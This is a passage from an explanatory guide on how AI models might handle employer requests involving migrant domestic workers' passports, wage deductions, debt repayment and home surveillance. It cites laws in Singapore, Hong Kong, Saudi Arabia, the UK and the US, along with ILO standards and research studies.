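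The US offence is much narrower because of its mental element. Under section 1592 of the U.S. Code, *Unlawful conduct with respect to documents in furtherance of trafficking*, a person must "knowingly" destroy, conceal, remove, confiscate or possess someone else's passport, immigration document or government identification. He must also do so in one of these circumstances:

1. in the course of committing or attempting forced labour, trafficking, involuntary servitude or a related crime
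2. with intent to commit one of those crimes
3. to restrict the person's freedom to move or travel, without lawful authority, in order to keep her working, when she is or has been a victim of a severe form of trafficking

A Texas family that puts its nanny's passport in a safe knowingly possesses it, but that alone meets none of the three conditions, so an assistant would be wrong to call it a federal crime. If the father writes that he is keeping the passport so that she can't quit before June, his message is evidence of the intent required by the second condition, but prosecutors would still have to prove that he meant to commit forced labour or another listed crime.

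Enforcement looks much milder than the maximum penalties. According to the Singapore Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Issue of Work permit holders* (2026), in most cases employers returned the passport promptly once officials stepped in, and those who refuse may lose the right to hire foreign workers. Getting the passport back quickly probably helps a worker more than a trial would, but an employer who expects only to have to return it has little reason to comply before anyone complains. *Ali's Story*, published by HOME, a Singapore charity that shelters migrant workers, describes a case in which the employer received only an advisory. The police told HOME that the immigration authority should investigate such cases, but that authority had no clear way for workers to report them.

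The U.S. State Department's *2024 Trafficking in Persons Report* recommends that Saudi Arabia's government keep investigating passport retention as possible trafficking, not solely as an administrative matter. It is harder to establish how often courts in Hong Kong, the UK or the US punish a household for holding a worker's passport.

### How common the practice is, and why employers do it

In a 2024 survey by Singapore's Ministry of Manpower, 68.4 per cent of work permit holders said they kept their own passport, so nearly a third did not. The survey excluded domestic workers, so the figure is at best a rough guide to what happens in private homes. HOME and Liberty Shared's *Behind Closed Doors* (2019) reports that employers had withheld the documents of almost all the domestic workers who came to HOME for help. Those women had serious complaints, so they don't represent domestic workers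 in general. They complained first of overwork, emotional abuse and unpaid wages, and the missing passport was not usually why they had left.

The ministry also asked workers whether they got their passports back when they requested them. TWC2 objects that this is like asking a shopkeeper whether a shoplifter returned the goods when asked. TWC2 is right about Singapore's law, because returning a passport does not undo the offence of taking it. But the question is close to the first part of the ILO's test, and the answers would help separate careless employers from those who use the passport to hold a worker. A good survey of households would include both questions.

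Employers may think it reasonable to hold a worker's documents to keep them safe or to make sure that the worker does not run away, according to IOM, the UN migration agency. Employers in Singapore also risk losing money if the worker disappears, because they can forfeit the security bond they put up. HOME and Liberty Shared argue that the bond encourages employers to withhold documents and control workers' movements. Other employers follow bad advice. Singapore's ministry has come across agencies that told employers to keep the passport, and its *Guidelines for EAs placing FDWs* forbid agencies to give this advice.

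### When safekeeping is voluntary

A family that offers to look after a worker's passport may be helping her. Replacing a lost one can take days at a consulate and cost more than she can easily afford, and she may share a room with a toddler who could damage it. Wee and Godina (2015) found that most male construction workers in Singapore were comfortable handing their passports to employers, because they often had no private space in their dormitories. Most kept their phones and wallets on them even while they slept. The arrangement caused problems when a man was injured or had a pay dispute with his employer, which was also when he most needed his passport.

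Better storage would have solved these men's problem without giving the employer control. Singapore's ministry suggests that households give the worker a drawer or cupboard. For work permit cards, which workers must hold at all times, the ministry's page *Can an employer hold on to a migrant worker's Work Permit card?* recommends lockers or similar storage with "unrestricted access". The Hong Kong Labour Department asks employers to provide enough space for a helper's belongings and not to inspect them. The model procedure in Tools for Transformation's *Annex A Administrative Procedures to Return Migrant Workers Passports* (2024) lets workers keep their passports either in secure, accessible storage that the employer provides or somewhere else.

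In a private home, storage is voluntary if the worker has her own locked space, holds the key and can open it at any hour without asking. A safe may fail this test because many have an override code, and a box in the parents' bedroom fails because she can't reach it while they are asleep. One check is whether she could take the passport out on her day off and leave with it before anyone noticed. A family that worries about loss can suggest that she make a copy and give it to a trusted friend, as Kalayaan advises. If she agrees, the family can keep a copy too.

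Some employers prefer to have the worker sign a form agreeing that they may hold her passport. According to *Combating forced labour* (2025), a handbook by the ILO and the International Organisation of Employers, agreeing to a job doesn't make the work voluntary unless the worker can also leave at any time. The same reasoning applies to a passport, since a signed form doesn't show that she can get it back months later.

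The signature is also weak evidence of what she wanted in March. A nanny who has just arrived knows that the family controls her job, her room and often her visa. Suppose 95 per cent of workers who were willing to hand over their passports would sign, and 90 per cent of those who were unwilling. If these invented figures are roughly right, a signature is only 1.06 times as likely from a willing worker as from an unwilling one, so an employer learns almost nothing from it about whether she was willing.

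A consent form also gives the employer little legal protection. Article 3 of the Saudi regulation makes any waiver that contradicts the worker's rights void during the contract, unless it favours her. In Singapore, the ministry's instruction applies even when the worker asks her employer to keep the passport. In the UK, real consent might support a reasonable excuse, but only while she still agreed. A form can still harm the worker if she believes it is binding and stops asking for her passport.

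### Four requests about documents

The answers below apply the four-question test to requests ranging from routine to coercive. The recommended arrangement, in which the worker controls her own papers, is lawful in all five places, so an assistant can give the basic advice without knowing the country. It does need to know the country to explain the law.

An employer may ask how to copy a worker's passport for a visa renewal. This is ordinary paperwork, and refusing to help could leave her without legal status. The assistant should list the pages the authority is likely to want and explain how to make a clear scan and store it securely. If the authority needs the original, the assistant should suggest that the worker go along or get a dated receipt saying who has the passport and when she will get it back. She should also have a copy of the application and know when her visa expires. The assistant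 should not suggest that the family keep the original until the next renewal.

The assistant should also help fully with a request to recommend a lockbox. It can suggest one that holds a passport, a phone and some cash, fixes to a shelf in the worker's room and lets her set the code. It should advise the family not to keep a spare key or override code. It should avoid models that alert the employer's phone when the box opens, because the worker could not then take out her passport privately. If the employer has said that only he will open the box, the assistant should explain why that is a problem and recommend one that she controls instead.

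The third employer wants a consent form that lets the family hold the worker's passport. He may mean well and think a written agreement is fair. But he could point to the form when she wants her passport back, and a locking drawer in her room would keep it safe anyway. The assistant should decline to write the form, explain why in a sentence or two, and offer a short note in her language instead: "Your passport and permit stay with you. The top drawer in your room locks, and you have the only key. If we need your passport for an application, we will ask you and give it back the same day." This note would also suit the nanny who arrives on Sunday.

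The note should not contain a waiver, a notice period for getting the passport back, or a statement that the worker gave it up freely. If the employer writes that the arrangement was the worker's idea, the assistant can accept this and still suggest the drawer. In Britain, Kalayaan's *Your Immigration Rights* likewise tells workers that an employer should not keep their passport for them.

The last request comes from an employer whose worker has asked for her passport. He wants help telling her that she will get it when her contract ends. She therefore lacks access on demand, and the refusal is meant to keep her in the job. The assistant should not write the message or supply excuses for delay. It also should not suggest giving her a photocopy instead, which would make the refusal look reasonable without making it any easier for her to leave.

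The assistant should tell the employer to return the passport now and offer to write a brief, polite message to go with it. It should also explain the law where he lives, which may persuade him if an appeal to fairness would not. In Saudi Arabia, for example, an employer who keeps a worker's passport risks a fine and a ban on recruiting. A worker there may also end her contract and keep her statutory rights if the employer breaches his fundamental obligations, so keeping her passport to stop her leaving could give her a legal ground to leave.

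The assistant can then help with the reason for the refusal. If he fears being left without childcare, it can help him agree a notice period with her or find cover. If he has lost the passport and is embarrassed to admit it, it can explain how to report the loss and suggest that he offer to pay for a replacement. If he says she owes him money for her flight, the assistant should treat the debt as a separate question, because she is entitled to her passport whether or not she owes him anything.

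## Requests to deduct, delay or withhold wages

An employer who says his worker owes him for her flight usually wants to take the money out of her wages. Whether the law allows this depends on what the money is for, and employers tend to use "deducting" for four different things. A lawful deduction is a sum the law lets them subtract for a particular reason, such as an unpaid day off or an advance. A penalty is a charge for something the worker broke or a fine for something like oversleeping, and the law may limit or forbid it. Late payment is paying her full wage after the day it was due. Withheld pay is money she has earned that the employer keeps so that she will stay to collect it.

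Deductions, delays and withheld wages can look identical on paper. Suppose a nanny earns 600 a month and receives 500. The missing 100 could be an instalment on an advance, a fine for a broken cup, a shortfall that the family will make up on Friday, or a "deposit" that she loses if she resigns. An assistant preparing a payslip for 500 can ask what the 100 is for, since the payslip needs a line for it anyway.

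### Late pay and pay held back to make her stay

The ILO counts late pay as an indicator of forced labour when the employer uses it to keep the worker in the job. The agency quotes a 16-year-old boy in Niger whose employer kept promising to pay him after the next sale. After 16 months, the boy wanted to leave and asked for what he was owed. The employer beat him and said he could go but would get nothing.

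Unpaid wages can keep a worker in a job almost as firmly when the family doesn't intend to trap her. Suppose a father loses his job and owes his mother's carer two months' wages. He would pay her if he could, but she can't afford to abandon the money, so she works a third month and is then owed more. His case doesn't fit the ILO's description of deliberate withholding, yet every unpaid month makes it more expensive for her to leave. Hong Kong's Labour Department advises employers who can no longer pay to end the contract in accordance with its terms (*Chapter 3* of its summary of employment law). An assistant should tell the father about that option and help him write down what he owes and when he will pay it, whether or not she stays.

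In Hong Kong, wages fall due at the end of the wage period, and the employer has seven days to pay them. A father whose own salary arrives on the fifth can therefore pay his helper that day. After seven days he owes interest, and if he wilfully fails to pay without a reasonable excuse, he risks a fine of HK$350,000 and three years in prison.

After a month without pay, the helper may treat the contract as terminated by her employer and claim payment in lieu of notice. An employer who withholds wages to keep her may therefore give her legal grounds to quit. She may find this right hard to use, however, because a helper must generally leave Hong Kong within two weeks of termination, according to the Labour Department's *Frequently Asked Questions*. That is very little time to pursue a wage claim.

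### What the conventions require

The ILO's Protection of Wages Convention of 1949 (No. 95) treats wages as the worker's own property. Article 6 forbids employers to limit her freedom to spend them. Article 8 allows deductions only under conditions and within limits set by national law, a collective agreement or an arbitration award. A private agreement between employer and worker is not on that list, so a signed form does not make a deduction acceptable. Article 9 prohibits any deduction that pays an employer, agent or recruiter in return for the worker getting or keeping her job.

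These rules would cover most problems in this field, but Article 2 lets governments exclude domestic service from some or all of them. The Domestic Workers Convention (No. 189) was partly meant to fill such gaps. Its Article 12 requires households to pay domestic workers directly in cash at least once a month. Households may pay by bank transfer, cheque or other lawful means if the worker consents, or if national law or a collective agreement provides for it.

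Article 12 also permits payment in kind for a limited proportion of the wage. The worker must agree to it, it must be for her personal use and benefit, and the household must value it fairly. A nanny's own meals could qualify, but her work apron shouldn't, and the ILO's accompanying Recommendation No. 201 expressly excludes uniforms and tools. Under the Recommendation, households also shouldn't deduct housing costs from the wages of a worker they require to live in, unless she agrees. Under Article 15, states should make sure agency fees do not come out of domestic workers' wages.

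### Deductions, board and recruitment fees in the five places

None of the five places has to follow Convention No. 189, and their own rules differ more on wages than on passports.

| Place | Deductions from wages | Food and lodging | Recruitment costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Work permit conditions govern domestic workers' pay, because the Employment Act and its list of deductions exclude them | Employer provides both | An agency may charge the worker up to one month's pay per contract year, with a maximum of two months |
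| Hong Kong | Only those on a fixed list, and generally no more than half the period's wages | Free lodging, and free food or an allowance of at least HK$1,236 a month | Employer pays visa, medical and similar fees; agency may charge the worker up to 10% of her first month's wages |
| Saudi Arabia | Only on listed grounds, such as damage she caused or an advance | Employer provides both, or an allowance | Employer pays and may not pass the cost on |
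| United Kingdom | Only if statute, the contract or her prior written consent allows it | Lodging counts towards the minimum wage up to a daily limit; meals do not | Agencies may not charge workers for finding them a job |
| United States | A charge for damage may not cut pay below the federal minimum wage; many states are stricter | The reasonable cost may count towards the minimum wage if she accepts it voluntarily | Depends on the visa and the state |

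The Hong Kong figures have been in force since October 2026. The other rows outline standing rules, which have exceptions, so an assistant should look up the current text before it tells an employer an amount.

In Hong Kong, the standard contract for migrant helpers requires the employer to provide free lodging and either free food or a food allowance, according to the Labour Department. An assistant that reads only the general law could easily get this wrong, because the list of permitted deductions in *Chapter 3* includes the value of food and accommodation that an employer supplies. The employer must also reimburse the helper if she has paid for her own visa or medical examination, and he may not deduct money from her wages to pay an agency on her behalf.

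Employers in Singapore are more likely to hire a worker who arrives in debt. Many pay the agency a sum that covers her share of the fees, then deduct it from her first months' wages. The law caps what a Singapore agency may charge her, but she may also have paid a recruiter at home. A family can avoid the problem by choosing an agency that charges the worker nothing, or by paying her share without recovering it.

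### What a broken vase costs in Hong Kong

Suppose a helper drops a vase worth HK$2,000. The minimum wage for helpers is HK$5,220 a month for contracts signed on or after 3 October 2026, up from HK$5,100, according to Hong Kong's Information Services Department, in *外傭最低工資增至5220元* (2026), and Xinhua's *Hong Kong lifts foreign domestic helper minimum wage by 2.35 pct* (2026). If she earns that minimum, her employer can work out the deduction as follows:

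1. He may deduct only for loss or damage caused by her neglect or default. If the toddler pulled the vase off the shelf, he may take nothing.
2. He may take the value of the damage or HK$300, whichever is lower. Here that is HK$300.
3. All damage deductions in the month must stay within a quarter of her wages, which is HK$1,305.
4. Together with most other deductions, they must also stay within half her wages, which is HK$2,610.

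He may therefore deduct HK$300 and must pay her HK$4,920. He can check whether his home insurance covers the other HK$1,700. For a helper still paid HK$5,100, a quarter of her wages is HK$1,275, but the deduction for the vase is still HK$300.

If a worker ruins five items in separate accidents, each worth more than HK$300, five deductions of HK$300 would come to HK$1,500, but the employer must stop at HK$1,305, a quarter of her monthly wages. Family CLIC's *Some other commonly envisaged issues*, a guide to Hong Kong family law, concludes that a court would probably not allow him to deduct the remaining HK$195 the next month, although the ordinance does not expressly forbid it.

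It is also unclear whether the limit covers a whole accident or each item broken in it. The Labour Department's limit is HK$300 "in any one case", while Family CLIC applies it to each damaged item. If a helper drops a tray with five expensive bowls, the limit is HK$300 if it covers the whole accident and HK$1,305 if it covers each bowl separately. The Daily Information Bulletin (1995), a Hong Kong government publication, gave the limit as "for each occasion", which supports the lower figure. An assistant should give that figure and mention the doubt, because an employer who deducts too much commits an offence with a maximum penalty of HK$100,000 and a year in prison. The bulletin also shows that the HK$300 cap is at least 31 years old, so inflation has shifted more of the cost of breakages to employers.

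Hong Kong's list of permitted deductions does not include fines, so an employer may not take HK$500 from a worker's wages as punishment. If she is absent, he may deduct pay in proportion to the time missed, which is about HK$174 for one day in a 30-day month.

### The same spreadsheet for a loan and for debt bondage

Suppose a worker paid 600 a month owes her employer 3,600 and repays 500 a month. She clears the debt in eight months, with a final payment of 100. Now suppose that the employer also charges her 150 for meals, 80 for her room and 50 in fines each month, and adds the 280 to what she owes. Her payments then reduce the debt by only 220 a month, and she needs seventeen months. The general rule is:

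Months to repay = debt ÷ (monthly repayment − new monthly charges), rounded up

| New charges each month | Monthly fall in the debt | Months to repay | Total repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 8 | 3,600 |
| 280 | 220 | 17 | 8,360 |
| 400 | 100 | 36 | 18,000 |
| 500 | 0 | Never | No limit |

With charges of 280 a month, the worker earns 10,200 over the seventeen months and keeps 1,840. Without them she would have kept 6,600. The charges have such a large effect because they reduce the part of her payment that would have gone toward the debt, so a modest increase can double the time she needs to repay it.

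A worker who owes her employer money needs a ban on new charges even more than a limit on instalments. Hong Kong's limit of half the wages would stop an employer from deducting 500 from a monthly wage of 600. Deducting 300 instead is easier on the worker, and she would repay a debt of 3,600 in a year if the employer added no charges. But if the employer still added 280 a month in charges, the balance would fall by only 20 a month and she would need fifteen years.

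An employer could keep both accounts in the same spreadsheet, with columns for the date, opening balance, repayment, new charges and closing balance, and the formulas would be correct in each. An assistant that checks only the arithmetic would therefore miss that one of them is debt bondage, because that depends on how the entries came to be made and what happens if the worker leaves.

The ILO says that in debt bondage, the employer or recruiter makes the debt hard to escape by undervaluing the work or inflating interest or charges for food and housing. It contrasts this with a normal loan from a bank or other independent lender on terms that both sides accept. In one of its examples, a worker at a mine in Pakistan had borrowed 20,000 rupees from a middleman and repaid all but 4,000 when the middleman falsely claimed that the worker owed 40,000.

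A fair loan from a household has a fixed sum and an end date, and the employer cannot add to it on his own. The worker has a copy of the account in a language she reads, and she can leave before she has repaid everything. She may still owe the balance, but the employer has to recover it by lawful means and can't keep her working until it is repaid. Her freedom to leave matters most, because a family can use even an accurate, interest-free debt to stop a worker from leaving.

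### Why domestic workers borrow, and from whom

Workers also owe money to people outside the household. *A $180 loan, a $1,040 demand* (Novia, 2026), an article in Singapore's *Straits Times*, describes Mary, a retiree whose helper of four years had flown home to the Philippines to visit her sick father. Loan sharks began ringing Mary. They said the helper had borrowed S$180 and now owed S$1,040, and sent pictures of her work permit showing Mary's name and address. The helper denied borrowing anything and then blocked Mary's number.

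No public agency counts how many of Singapore's migrant domestic workers, who numbered 323,800 in June 2026, are in debt. The latest figures specific to these workers cover 2013 to September 2018, when there were about 460 reports involving unlicensed lending, or roughly 80 a year. That is surely an undercount, since a worker who fears losing her job has good reason to hide a debt.

A rule meant to protect workers may have shifted some of their borrowing to shops that sell goods on instalment. In July 2019 Singapore lowered the cap on what foreign workers earning under S$10,000 a year could borrow in total from licensed moneylenders, from S$1,500 to S$500. Billy Lee, a pastor whose charity helps indebted workers, told Novia that these shops have since taken the moneylenders' place. A worker can buy jewellery with little or no money down, pawn it and send the cash home, but she still owes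 the shop. According to *A $180 loan, a $1,040 demand* (2026), AsiaOne's reprint of the Novia article, one shop sold a gold necklace for S$1,320 over five months and charged S$90 for each late instalment. Equal monthly instalments would be S$264, or 44 per cent of a S$600 monthly wage.

Lee thinks the shops like these customers because fear of being sent home makes them repay. A lender who isn't the employer can therefore exploit an employer-tied visa. The evidence comes mainly from one charity and a reporter's review of contracts, but the low wages and the loan cap make this account plausible.

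An assistant should not treat every loan from an employer as suspicious. A worker who needs S$500 for a hospital bill may be much better off with an interest-free advance from the family than with an instalment shop. But the family also controls her job and her room, so its written terms need to be better than an independent lender's.

Employers in Mary's position may ask whether to pay the lender and deduct the money from the helper's wages. In Hong Kong, deducting wages to repay a helper's debt to an agency or other third party is unlawful, according to the Labour Department's *Underpaying foreign domestic helpers is a serious offence*. Family CLIC says employers there have no duty to repay a helper's debts. In both Hong Kong and Singapore, the assistant should suggest keeping the messages and going to the police, and it can also suggest that the helper get advice. *Aidha launches free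 financial education course, in-person helpdesk for domestic workers* (Wong, 2026) reports that the charity began offering both services in Singapore in August 2026.

A worker can be in debt and unpaid at the same time. According to AsiaOne's *Nearly 240 migrant workers go without pay for up to 2 months* (2026), nearly 240 migrants in Singapore's process industry went without wages for up to two months, and some had reportedly paid as much as S$12,000 for their jobs. They were not domestic workers. They had colleagues in the same position and a union leader who publicised their case, whereas an unpaid live-in carer is usually the only employee.

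### The UK's recognition of financial exploitation

Recruitment debt can do serious harm even when nobody forces the worker to do anything. Ali (not his real name), a Pakistani care worker, borrowed £22,000 from relatives to pay an agent for a job in a British care home. He arrived with his family in October 2023 and found that the job did not exist. British officials decided he was not a potential victim of modern slavery, and he challenged the decision in court.

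In November 2026 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, agreed to recognise the financial exploitation of migrant workers as modern slavery, according to Freedom United's *Scammed migrant worker pushes UK to change modern slavery policy*, which cites the *Guardian*. The ministry conceded in a court order that it had taken "an unduly narrow approach to the concept of exploitation". Once the change takes effect, people in Ali's position will be able to seek support as potential victims.

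Other workers have made similar claims. In *AOP v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a High Court judgment, Ridge (2026) describes an Indian national who paid £10,000 to a care company after its manager promised a job. ATLEU, a legal charity for trafficking victims, had already argued in *Fake jobs and the Skilled Worker Visa* that such schemes meet the definition of exploitation in 2022 regulations. It said the Home Office was reluctant to accept this even when it agreed that a worker had been recruited by deception.

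The concession goes beyond the ILO's definition of forced labour, because Ali's agent took money from him by deception but did not exact any work. It concerns who can get support as a victim, not whether the agent is guilty of a crime. Ali was also not a live-in domestic worker, and a carer who paid the same fee for a real job in a private house might find it harder to rely on his case. Prosecutors may have another route, since Britain's new labour inspectorate can consider fraud charges for serious exploitation that falls short of slavery, according to Business Quarter's *Fair Work Agency expands exploitation enforcement powers* (2026).

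The case gives assistants a reason to consider the fee as well as the job. If an agent asks for a letter offering a care post in Leeds in return for £10,000, the assistant should decline to write it and explain that British agencies may not charge people for finding them work. It can do this without checking whether the post exists.

### Four requests about pay

Requests for payslips are the simplest, and the assistant should help fully because a good payslip makes it harder to cheat the worker. It should list the pay period, the full wage, the reason for every deduction, the amount paid and the date. For the broken vase, the payslip would show wages of HK$5,220, a deduction of HK$300 with the date of the accident, and a payment of HK$4,920 into the helper's own account. She should get the payslip in a language she reads and sign for the money only after it arrives.

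The assistant should refuse to produce a payslip for wages that the family did not pay. It should also point out any unlawful deduction before calculating the pay, even if the employer asked only for the total. If the assistant can also run payroll, a mistaken deduction could repeat every month.

When an employer asks for a repayment schedule, the assistant needs to know what the debt is for. If a Hong Kong employer wants his helper to repay her visa fee, the assistant should tell him that she owes him nothing. If she has asked for an advance of 600 for her mother's medical treatment, the assistant can draft terms like these: "We have lent you 600. We will take 100 from your wages each month from January to June. We will not add interest or other charges. You may leave this job before you have repaid us, and we will still pay your final wages on time." The employer should check that the deductions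 are legal where he lives and that she can live on what remains.

An employer may ask the assistant to add a column for penalties to the repayment schedule, or a rule that the worker can't resign until the balance is zero. Both would make it harder for her to leave, so under the four-question test the assistant should offer the schedule without them. If the employer says he is afraid of losing the money when she leaves, the assistant can suggest lending her a smaller sum.

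Employers who ask for a list of fines, such as 20 for oversleeping, 50 for a burnt shirt and 100 for coming home late, are usually tired of repeating their instructions. In Hong Kong, the assistant should not draft the list, because fines for oversleeping or lateness are unlawful and any deduction for the shirt falls under the rules on damage. It can instead write a clear rota or a short note on how to iron delicate clothes. In Britain, a written contract might permit some deductions, so the assistant has to consider the minimum wage and the effect on the worker. It should always leave out fines for resigning and any term that carries unpaid fines forward as debt.

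A plan to hold pay until departure is the most dangerous of these requests, although it can sound kind. One employer may write, "I'd like to save her salary for her and give it to her when she goes home, so she doesn't waste it." Another may write that he wants to hold it so that she finishes her contract. In both cases, a worker earning 600 a month who wanted to leave after ten months would have to leave 6,000 in wages with her employer. The assistant should decline to draw up either plan and tell both employers to pay the worker each month. Since 2019, Singapore has barred households from safekeeping a domestic worker's money, including her wages, whatever their reason.

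The first employer can help his worker open a savings account in her own name that he can't access. The second can pay his worker's wages in full and on time, and offer her a bonus for finishing the contract. She then has a reason to stay but keeps what she has already earned if she leaves. If he answers that a bonus is too expensive and he would rather withhold her last three months' pay, the assistant should explain that the ILO treats such withholding as a sign of forced labour, and offer to help him work out what he owes her now.

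## Requests to watch and record a worker

A camera can affect a live-in worker at any hour. Employers ask assistants where to mount cameras, whether they have to tell the worker about them, how to track her phone, and what her messages say. Many of these employers have a baby or a frail parent at home who can't tell them how the day went.

A live-in worker's workplace is also her home, so a hallway camera can record when she gets up at night, who visits her and whether she walks out with a suitcase. A doorbell camera can alert an employer across town that she is leaving. Under "restriction of movement", the ILO's 2012 booklet mentions surveillance cameras and guards as ways to control workers' movements inside the workplace.

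A camera can make it harder for a carer to leave even if it doesn't face the door. If she believes the family can hear her in the kitchen, she may not ring a charity or a new employer from there, and she may have nowhere else to make the call. The effect depends largely on which rooms the camera covers, whether it records sound and whether she has a private place to go.

### Why families want cameras

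For *They Didn’t Buy Their Smart TV to Watch Me with the Kids* (2025), Abu-Salma, Choy and colleagues interviewed 25 nannies and 16 parents in the United States in 2019. All but one of the parents had a camera indoors. Many used it to look in on their children or pets during the working day, and several said this was different from watching the nanny. Others wanted to see whether she was doing her job, and a few hoped to deter or discover abuse. One parent said of the nanny, "you are still a stranger to me and to my daughter", and thought a camera would also protect a nanny whom a child had falsely accused.

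Employers elsewhere give similar reasons. In Singapore, they use cameras to deter helpers from abusing relatives and to make sure no strangers come in, according to the Inquirer's 2015 report *'Maid cameras' in Singapore toilets hit*. In *Examining Power Dynamics and User Privacy in Smart Technology Use* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2023), households in Jordan said they were monitoring their homes, not deliberately monitoring the worker.

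The person receiving care may benefit most from recording. A woman with dementia may be unable to report a slap or a fall, and her daughter may have no other way to learn of it. But a camera in the mother's bedroom also records the carer washing and dressing her. If the mother can still express a view, the family should ask her too.

The evidence that cameras detect abuse is thin. Abu-Salma and colleagues cite a survey of care-facility administrators, many of whom believed that cameras in residents' rooms would help deter and detect abuse. A smaller but sizeable group expected lower morale and less trust. The survey covered only what managers expected, not how many cases cameras had found. None of the parents interviewed mentioned firing a nanny over footage, though a few nannies had lost a job that way or knew someone who had. One said her employers fired her for using her phone for about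 ten minutes, which she believed was an excuse for religious discrimination.

Home footage has helped convict carers in individual cases, so cameras can catch abuse. It is unclear how often they do, how much abuse they prevent, and whether an abuser moves to another room. For the parents of a baby who can't talk, even a small chance of noticing harm may justify a visible camera, and an assistant should treat a request for one as ordinary.

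### What workers describe

Workers object most to cameras that cover them when they are resting or undressed. For *Exploring the Privacy and Security Challenges Faced by Migrant Domestic Workers* (2025), He, Zhan and colleagues interviewed 26 domestic workers in China, 17 of whom lived with their employers, and five agency employees. A live-in babysitter accepted a camera aimed at the baby but not one aimed at her bed, because men in the family could watch the recordings. A carer said that a camera robot stayed beside him while he worked, and that an employer checked his phone's location when he was out with friends. One agency employee said that real-time GPS trackers made workers feel as if they were in prison.

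Child safety does not explain every camera in a worker's bedroom. HOME's *No Privacy, No Space* (2017) describes Flordeliza, a Filipino worker in Singapore whose employer put a camera in her bedroom although she did not share the room with anyone in her care. She could tell from the camera's blinking light that it was on at night.

A camera can also reinforce an employer's in-person threats. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 domestic workers in the UK. One, a Filipino nanny, recalled an earlier job in which her employer saw on camera that a colleague was using a phone and demanded to check it, and someone slapped the colleague. When the nanny faced the same demand, she handed over her phone at once.

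Employers can also use recordings for sexual blackmail. Melbourne Asia Review's *Domestic workers in Southeast Asia are increasingly facing technology-facilitated sexual violence* draws on focus groups and on interviews in Kuala Lumpur between May and August 2024 with eight domestic workers and five charity staff. One worker described a friend whose employer had put cameras in the bathroom she used. He told the friend he could see her naked, and when she refused his advances, he threatened to release the video. The account is second-hand, but it shows why a ban on bathroom cameras should apply whatever reason the employer gives.

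Much of the conflict in less extreme cases comes from parents and nannies misreading each other. Most parents in the American interviews thought they should tell the nanny about indoor cameras, but fewer had done so. Only one had decided not to tell her. Others thought the camera was easy to see, or took the nanny's silence to mean she didn't mind. Nannies said they kept silent because asking might suggest they had something to hide. They had some reason to worry, since most parents said they would be reluctant to hire a nanny who objected to recording.

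*Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes* (Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues, 2022) had earlier used the same 25 nanny interviews to study how cameras affect relations with employers, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

Many workers see benefits in cameras, chiefly because footage can prove they did nothing wrong. An agency employee in China described a client who blamed a nanny after a baby hurt its nose. The video showed that the nanny was not at fault, but the agency employee pointed out that the client could still end her contract at any time. Footage protects a worker much less when her employer controls the recording and can dismiss her whatever it shows.

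Research in Jordan suggests that attitudes can harden over time. In 2022, Albayaydh and Flechais carried out 30 interviews with households, workers, policymakers and activists. One employer said that Jordanians must tell visitors about cameras out of respect, while workers said that families did not discuss the devices with them. A follow-up study, *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026), drew on 28 interviews from 2025, 16 of them with people from the first round. Jordan had passed a data-protection law in between, but it was unclear how the law applied inside homes. Employers who had spoken of safety in 2022 now also said that the law did not forbid cameras. Workers had become less likely to object and more likely to adjust their behaviour.

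The second round included only seven households and seven workers, so some of the change could come from who took part. The other studies are also too small to show how common these practices are. Half of the Chinese workers were men, though most workers in the occupation are women, and the British study recruited only people who already worked around AI-enabled devices. Of the American nannies, only the au pairs lived with their employers.

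Workers may worry more about other threats than about employer monitoring. *They Look at Vulnerability and Use That to Abuse You* (2022) reports on workshops in Britain with 32 migrant domestic workers, who named government surveillance first, scams and harassment second, and employer monitoring third.

### What AI features add

Someone has to watch the footage from an ordinary camera. Three cameras running from seven in the morning to seven at night produce 36 hours of video a day, more than any parent can watch. AI removes most of that work. Cameras of the kind He and colleagues studied in Britain can recognise faces, detect crying, summarise events and draw inferences from behaviour.

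Consumer home cameras now include these features. In October 2025, Google announced Gemini features for its home cameras, including written descriptions of clips, a daily summary called Home Brief, and a way to search recorded events by asking questions. That December, Amazon's camera company, Ring, introduced Familiar Faces, which names people the owner has labelled. Availability depends on the household's country, devices and subscription.

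A parent can therefore ask what the nanny did all afternoon and get an answer in seconds, but the answer may be wrong. A system that labels 80 clips a day and gets 95 per cent of them right would mislabel four a day, or 104 in a month of 26 working days, and a parent who reads only the summary would not know which ones. Cameras triggered by motion also miss quiet work. If a nanny sits for an hour with a sleeping baby on her chest, the summary may show an hour without activity.

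British workers feared that employers would use alerts about a crying baby to measure how fast they responded. One described a camera that turned towards her while she held a crying baby, and said of such devices, "It feels like it's watching what kind of person I am". She had also found a previous worker's name still stored in the household's system and wondered what would remain of her own data. Voice assistants that remember past conversations make it more likely that a worker's data will remain after she leaves, unless the family deletes her profile and recordings.

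### What the law requires of a household

Most data-protection laws exempt personal or household activities, so people can film a birthday party, for example, without sending a legal notice first. Singapore's law exempts people acting in a personal or domestic capacity. Hong Kong's exempts data that someone holds only to manage personal, family or household affairs. Saudi Arabia's exempts personal or family use as long as the person does not publish the data or disclose it to others. The United States has no general federal data-protection law, and state laws mostly regulate businesses.

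It is less clear whether the exemption still applies when the camera also records an employee. Hiring a nanny is a normal part of running a household, which supports applying the exemption. But the employer may also use the footage to judge her work, discipline her or dismiss her, as a company would.

UK data protection law exempts only a "purely personal or household activity", so whether it covers a family that records its nanny depends on how strictly "purely" is read. Albayaydh and Flechais write that the European law on which it is based does not cover individuals' use of smart devices at home. Yet in their British study, Albayaydh and colleagues assume that employers must tell domestic workers about monitoring and its purpose. They cite the regulator's old employment code, which newer guidance on monitoring workers replaced in 2023. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that a home camera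 covering a public footpath was not purely household activity. That case concerned passers-by, but it suggests a narrow reading of the exemption, and a British family would be wise to act as if the law applies to monitoring its nanny.

Even where it applies, the exemption removes only data-protection duties. Laws on voyeurism, harassment, interception and employment still apply to the family. An assistant that checks only data-protection law could tell an employer that a camera is allowed when another law forbids it. The exemption also does not cover an agency that installs its own cameras in clients' homes, as two of the Chinese agencies did.

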